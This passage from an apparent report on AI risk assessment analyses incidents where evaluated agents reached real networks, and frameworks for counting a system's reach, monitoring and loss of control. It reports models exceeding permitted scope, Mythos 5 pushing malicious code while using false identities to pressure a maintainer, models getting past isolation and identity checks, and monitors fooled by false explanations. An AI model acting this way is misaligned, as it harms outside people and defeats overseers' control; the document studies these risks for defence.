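In the AISI incident, unlike the other four, the institute had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

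Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) were affected, as was one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). These figures come closer to a rate because every run had a connection. But the runs were not independent, since one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear impossible to solve within its scope.

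In AISI's most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer, who was suspicious and refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but acknowledges that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. In Anthropic's test, 15 automatic systems ran Mythos 5's package within an hour. The two cases show that much can depend on whether a person has to approve a step, though they can't establish that people are the better barrier.

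AISI also noticed the problem much sooner. The activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. They were surprised by the kind of outgoing traffic rather than its presence, since they knew the system was online.

AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, which separated the agents from the institute's other systems. The reach R was much larger than the permitted set A, and AISI relied on the models to stay within A. Anthropic and Irregular made a different mistake. They believed that the network itself kept R small. Checking for an open connection would have warned them, but AISI already knew that its connection was open. AISI needed to limit which addresses the models could contact, and it is now adding such controls. AISI (2026) concludes that test environments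 must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

### Stated limits and actual connections

Writing "You have no internet access" in a prompt had no effect on the network. It may have made things worse by giving the models a reason to explain away evidence that they were online. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". This kind of instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured.

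Instructions also have limits. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted scope right before its next action, but only 40% of the time when they inserted it three turns earlier. An instruction given once at the start of a run of nearly 2,000 actions could therefore lose much of its influence.

Anthropic therefore also asks partners to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, by having the model try to get out under close supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. It also asks them to check that the exercise has a solution and to monitor each run live. If the seal fails, a monitor can still stop the run, whereas the tests in the four incidents had depended largely on the configuration.

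The four incidents provide little evidence about whether a model could defeat good isolation, because the models found an open path. Isolation that is in place can also fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July, the company's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

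These cases show that an operator's mistaken belief that a system is offline can go unnoticed for months, even at a company that tests for dangerous behaviour. Trying to open an outside connection before the Mythos 5 run could have revealed the mistake. It would have been far harder to predict that, once the connection was open, the model's actions could affect a security company that appeared nowhere in the exercise. All the computers in these cases were connected to other machines, so the cases don't show whether a model could send anything out of a computer with no such connection.

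## Counting reach in a risk assessment

To count a system's reach, an assessor has to find out which connections it has and estimate which others it could gain once it starts acting. Mythos 5, for example, gained access to a security company's database while it was acting.

### Capability, propensity and deployment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review written for governments and led by Yoshua Bengio, says three factors would have to be present for people to lose control of an AI system. The system would need capabilities that could undermine human control and a tendency to use them harmfully. People would also have to deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access to cause harm.

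The Mythos 5 incident fell far short of a loss of control in the sense that regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. But all three factors contributed to the incident. The model could publish malicious code, it kept going when it should have stopped, and its computer was online.

For a single harmful action, an assessor can write

expected harm = P(attempt) × P(success if attempted) × size of the harm

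Propensity affects the first term, and capability mainly affects the second. Reach affects the last two, because a model can't delete a database it can't access, and deleting a hospital's records does more harm than deleting a test file.

The report divides the deployment environment into criticality, access and permissions. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI deals with, such as a power grid or a bank. Access covers the channels available to it, such as an internet connection, and permissions are the particular actions it is authorised to take. An assistant can have access without permission, for example when an administrator switches off ChatGPT's Google Drive tool but leaves a logged-in browser running.

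Some researchers use only two factors. *SysAdmin* (2026), which tests whether models seek power, holds that a loss of control requires strong capabilities and the propensity to use them to take control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also sorts a system's relevant properties into capabilities and propensities. It does not assess whether strict guardrails could stop a dangerous system, because their effectiveness depends on the system's propensities and because researchers disagree about whether any safety measures would be enough for a highly capable one.

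In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the testing organisation Apollo Research concentrate on deployment rather than capabilities. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities would lead to a loss of control, or at what level, but an operator can list a system's accounts today and close the ones it doesn't need. Stix and her co-authors still warn that a future system could manipulate badly informed users into giving it more accounts.

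These approaches differ mainly in how they treat access that nobody has granted. The second term of the formula can be divided to show this:

P(success if attempted) = P(access) × P(success with access)

If the operator has given the system access, P(access) is 1. Otherwise, it is the chance that the system gains access on its own. A two-factor account includes this chance in capability, while a list of permissions omits it.

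### How developers' risk reports treat reach

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) assesses how likely Claude Mythos Preview is to attempt a harmful action and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. It covers reach in its description of how people use the model, not in a separate rating. Anthropic considers serious harm much less likely if people review a model's work closely than if it works like a senior employee with little supervision.

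Mythos Preview was already working with little supervision in parts of Anthropic. It could not manage access controls, but Anthropic wrote that it had the opportunity to carry out most of the harmful actions under consideration, so limited access alone could not rule those actions out. Anthropic's "very low" risk rating therefore depended mostly on evidence about the model's behaviour and on the chance of catching the model if it took a harmful action.

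In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk to "low", partly because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In its new report, Anthropic multiplied the probability of harmful misalignment, the expected harm if it occurs, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Reach affects the last two figures, so a reader can't easily tell how much the rating would change if Anthropic withdrew some of a model's access.

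Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), accepts that this multiplication is correct by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the terms. He also points out that Anthropic missed three real break-ins until it searched its old records. Those misses make an estimate of how much harm monitoring would prevent look less reliable.

An unreleased model can have fewer users than a public one but more access to critical systems. Anthropic, for example, doesn't plan to release its Model 2. Keeping a model inside the company greatly reduces the number of people who can use it, but a model that helps with research there may be able to alter safety experiments or the training data of later models, two of the dangers Anthropic examines.

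OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that "with the right tools and access" the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating therefore describes what the model could do with suitable tools and access, and OpenAI then limits who may provide them. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI also added monitoring for misaligned behaviour wherever outside customers run the model with tools.

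### Authority, persistence and coupling

Zhu and Cai describe a system's position in more detail, using three dimensions that can vary independently.

Delegated authority is what the system may change and whose approval it needs. With the least authority, it only makes recommendations. With more, it can take reversible actions that somebody approves, and with the most, it changes things directly. An instruction such as "Handle my travel" leaves this authority undefined, including the spending limit, whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable, and who may see the traveller's passport. Zhu and Cai recommend translating such requests into limits that software can enforce and that expire on a set date.

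Temporal persistence is how long goals, memory and permissions last. Zhu and Cai treat lasting permissions as a different kind of risk from lasting memory, because the user's circumstances may have changed since granting them. For example, if a user let an assistant pay a plumber last month, deleting its memory of the payment would not remove its access to the bank account.

Environmental coupling is how directly actions affect live systems. A practice website can be reset after every mistake, but a mistake in a real shop can affect customers, and one in a laboratory can ruin samples that can be used only once. How realistic an environment looks is a poor guide to its coupling, since a huge simulated landscape may run entirely inside a resettable program, while a short message to a bank can move real money.

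A laboratory robot that repeats a fixed procedure every night has close coupling and long persistence but little authority. A coding agent may have broad authority for an hour over a disposable copy of a project. A single scale of "autonomy" would hide this difference. The three dimensions don't fully cover access that a system obtains for itself. An assessor also needs to test the actual connections, as the cases of supposedly offline systems showed.

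### One model in four configurations

The table below compares different deployments of the same model. The offline system receives only text, and the public chatbot has no tools. The assistant and the laboratory agent do not need approval for each action, although their operators could require it.

| Configuration | Routes to an effect | Human decisions in between | Speed | Can the effect be undone? |
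|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline system with one trained reader | The reader's actions, or a connection nobody noticed | The reader considers every answer | Minutes to days | Often, because the reader can discard a bad answer before acting |
| Public chatbot with image input | Many users who follow advice, run code or change their minds | Each user decides, often with little checking | Seconds for code, longer for other advice | Only case by case, because the operator can't recall advice that users have followed |
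| Assistant with write access to email and payments | Messages, transfers, and whatever recipients do next | None before sending, though a bank or recipient may step in | Seconds | Some payments can be reversed, but a recipient can't unread an email |
| Agent connected to a laboratory | Instruments, samples, and programs left running on the equipment | People set the limits and supply materials | Fractions of a second to days | Settings can be restored, but used samples and broken parts can't |

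Removing image input from the chatbot would leave its row almost unchanged. Users could no longer send it a photo of a broken boiler, so some of its advice would be worse, and attackers could no longer hide instructions in pictures. The chatbot could still affect the world only through its users. Giving photographs to the offline system wouldn't add a way for it to affect the world either. Image input matters more for the assistant, which could use it to operate a payment page that has no API, but only because its harness carries out the clicks.

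The new routes in the last two rows come from tools. If the assistant had to wait for approval, it would have the same routes, but a person would decide whether each email or payment went ahead, and the assistant could act only as fast as that person reviewed its requests.

A rough calculation separates these effects. Suppose a system produces *r* actions or answers a day, and a share *e* of them would cause harm. People stop a share *c* of the harmful ones beforehand, and it takes *t* days for somebody to notice the rest and stop the system. The number of harmful effects is then

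N = *r* × *e* × (1 − *c*) × *t*

Both examples here assume *e* = 1% and *t* = 2 days. If the offline system gives 20 answers a day and its reader stops 90% of the harmful ones, N is 0.04. If the assistant takes 2,000 actions a day with nobody checking, N is 40. This is a thousandfold increase, with a factor of 100 from the larger number of actions that tools allow and a factor of 10 from removing the person. Putting the person back might not reduce N by the full factor of 10, because someone approving 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each.

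If the public chatbot gives a million answers a day and its users also stop 90% of the harmful ones, it would cause 2,000 harmful effects a day, many more than this one assistant. Most would probably be small, and a company that runs many assistants could cause more. But an assessment that starts counting only when a model receives tools would leave out all of the chatbot's harmful effects.

Organisations also use scoring systems for this kind of comparison. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the systems it can access, and whether its actions are reversible. One score of 3 puts the agent in the highest risk tier. If it scored 3 for its power to make payments and 1 for everything else, its average would be only

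(3 + 11 × 1) / 12 ≈ 1.17

so the rule prevents eleven reassuring scores from hiding a dangerous one. It also puts very different systems together. A public chatbot gets a 3 because its effects are public-facing, an assistant with full authority to make payments gets one too, and so does a laboratory agent whose actions are irreversible. None of the twelve dimensions measures how skilled the model is. An offline system could therefore score 1 throughout even if its model could find its own way online, although Liu and her co-authors do ask users to repeat the assessment when an agent's capabilities change.

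### Why a test without tools can mislead

A model's test score depends on its harness as well as its weights. If *s*(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, an assessor who wants to know what the model could do needs

max *s*(M, H)

over all the harnesses that somebody might realistically build. A test in one harness gives only a lower bound on this, and the bound can become less accurate as people build better harnesses after the test.

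SWE-agent, the coding agent with commands designed for models, showed in 2024 that a model's tools affect how much it can do. Zhu and Cai report that it solved 12.5% of SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from software projects. On a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% with SWE-agent's commands and 11% with an ordinary command line. An assessor who used only the command line would have undercounted the problems it could solve by almost two fifths.

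In robot tests by Berman and colleagues in 2026, a cursor for reading distances raised Mythos Preview's success rate in the kitchen more than fivefold. In Artificial Analysis' office tests, replacing the browser with code tools made little difference to the top models, because they already did nearly everything correctly. A new interface can therefore make the most difference where a model knows what to do but has no good way of doing it, so a low score in these areas is weak evidence of safety.

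The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tool access can also change what red teamers find. Finding no problem does not mean the risk is low, especially if the testers had little access.

Testing what a model tends to do also requires giving it tools. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the security systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to access those targets in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Without tools, neither model would have had anything to attack. Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute, since Mythos 5 often attacked in simulations where it said that attacking would hurt real people.

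A test with tools can also overstate the risk of an ordinary product. OpenAI measured Astra's hacking skill with the access it gives approved security researchers, and most customers get a more restricted version. The higher score is still the relevant one for assessing the risk if someone steals the weights. Zhu and Cai recommend changing the model, interface, memory and number of retries one at a time to find out where a result comes from.

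### Granted power and acquired reach

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish capability from power in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that risk depends mainly on how much of it people give a system. They expect organisations to try a system on less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions. Organisations can also give it only the permissions it needs, monitor it and set up ways to stop it.

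Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, reach the opposite conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a sufficiently capable system would obtain money, helpers and computers from almost any starting point. Nobody can say exactly how, but they don't find that reassuring, since a novice can predict losing to a strong chess program without predicting its moves. On this view, the differences between the table's four rows would soon disappear.

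Both positions allow for serious harm from weaker systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, for instance by relying on it badly. The positions differ on whether AI systems will become able to obtain new access faster than defenders, who also have AI, can notice and stop them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect this to happen if developers continue. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences and restrictions to improve along with the systems.

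Suppose each attempt has a probability *g* of gaining access. If it fails, the defenders have a probability *d* of detecting it and stopping the system for good. Otherwise the system tries again. The chance that it eventually gains access is

*g* / (*g* + (1 − *g*)*d*)

The value of *d* can matter a lot. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it couldn't. If *g* were 1% and every flag stopped the run, the system would gain access about 50% of the time at the lower flagging rate and 2% at the higher one. The real difference could be smaller or larger, because a monitor fooled by a false explanation once will probably be fooled by it again. Still, the example shows that the level at which the two sides diverge depends on the defenders as well as on the model.

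Recent evidence suggests that *g* is rising. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also gained full control of a protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user account. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, had judged that models could not reliably get past identity checks. By the summer, Mythos 5 had failed a phone check and then found an email service that let it avoid one.

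These cases don't yet establish what Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Mythos 5 started with an open internet connection and obtained only its later access for itself. The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence that models can extend their own reach, because OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them offline. OpenAI believes the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the incident. Astra succeeded in tests that gave it software to attack, so its results don't show how far it could get if it could only exchange text with one careful reader.

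The evidence about *d* and propensity is mixed. Astra attacked none of the tempting targets, although it is the better hacker, so greater capability does not always bring more attempts. However, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol.

A system confined to a text window would have to act through its reader. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Models did better than both elite debaters and professional canvassers in the experiments, which counts somewhat against the prediction. But a person has far less to lose by giving away part of a £1 bonus than by releasing an AI against an employer's orders.

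Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also depends on people using the limits available to them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that competition may push companies to spend less on restricting access and permissions. Stix and colleagues expect growing incentives to give systems both, and think it very likely that society will eventually face a threat of losing control. OpenAI did accept a delay after the Hugging Face incident, pausing some of Astra's training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring. But experienced Claude Code users often let the program run without approving each step.
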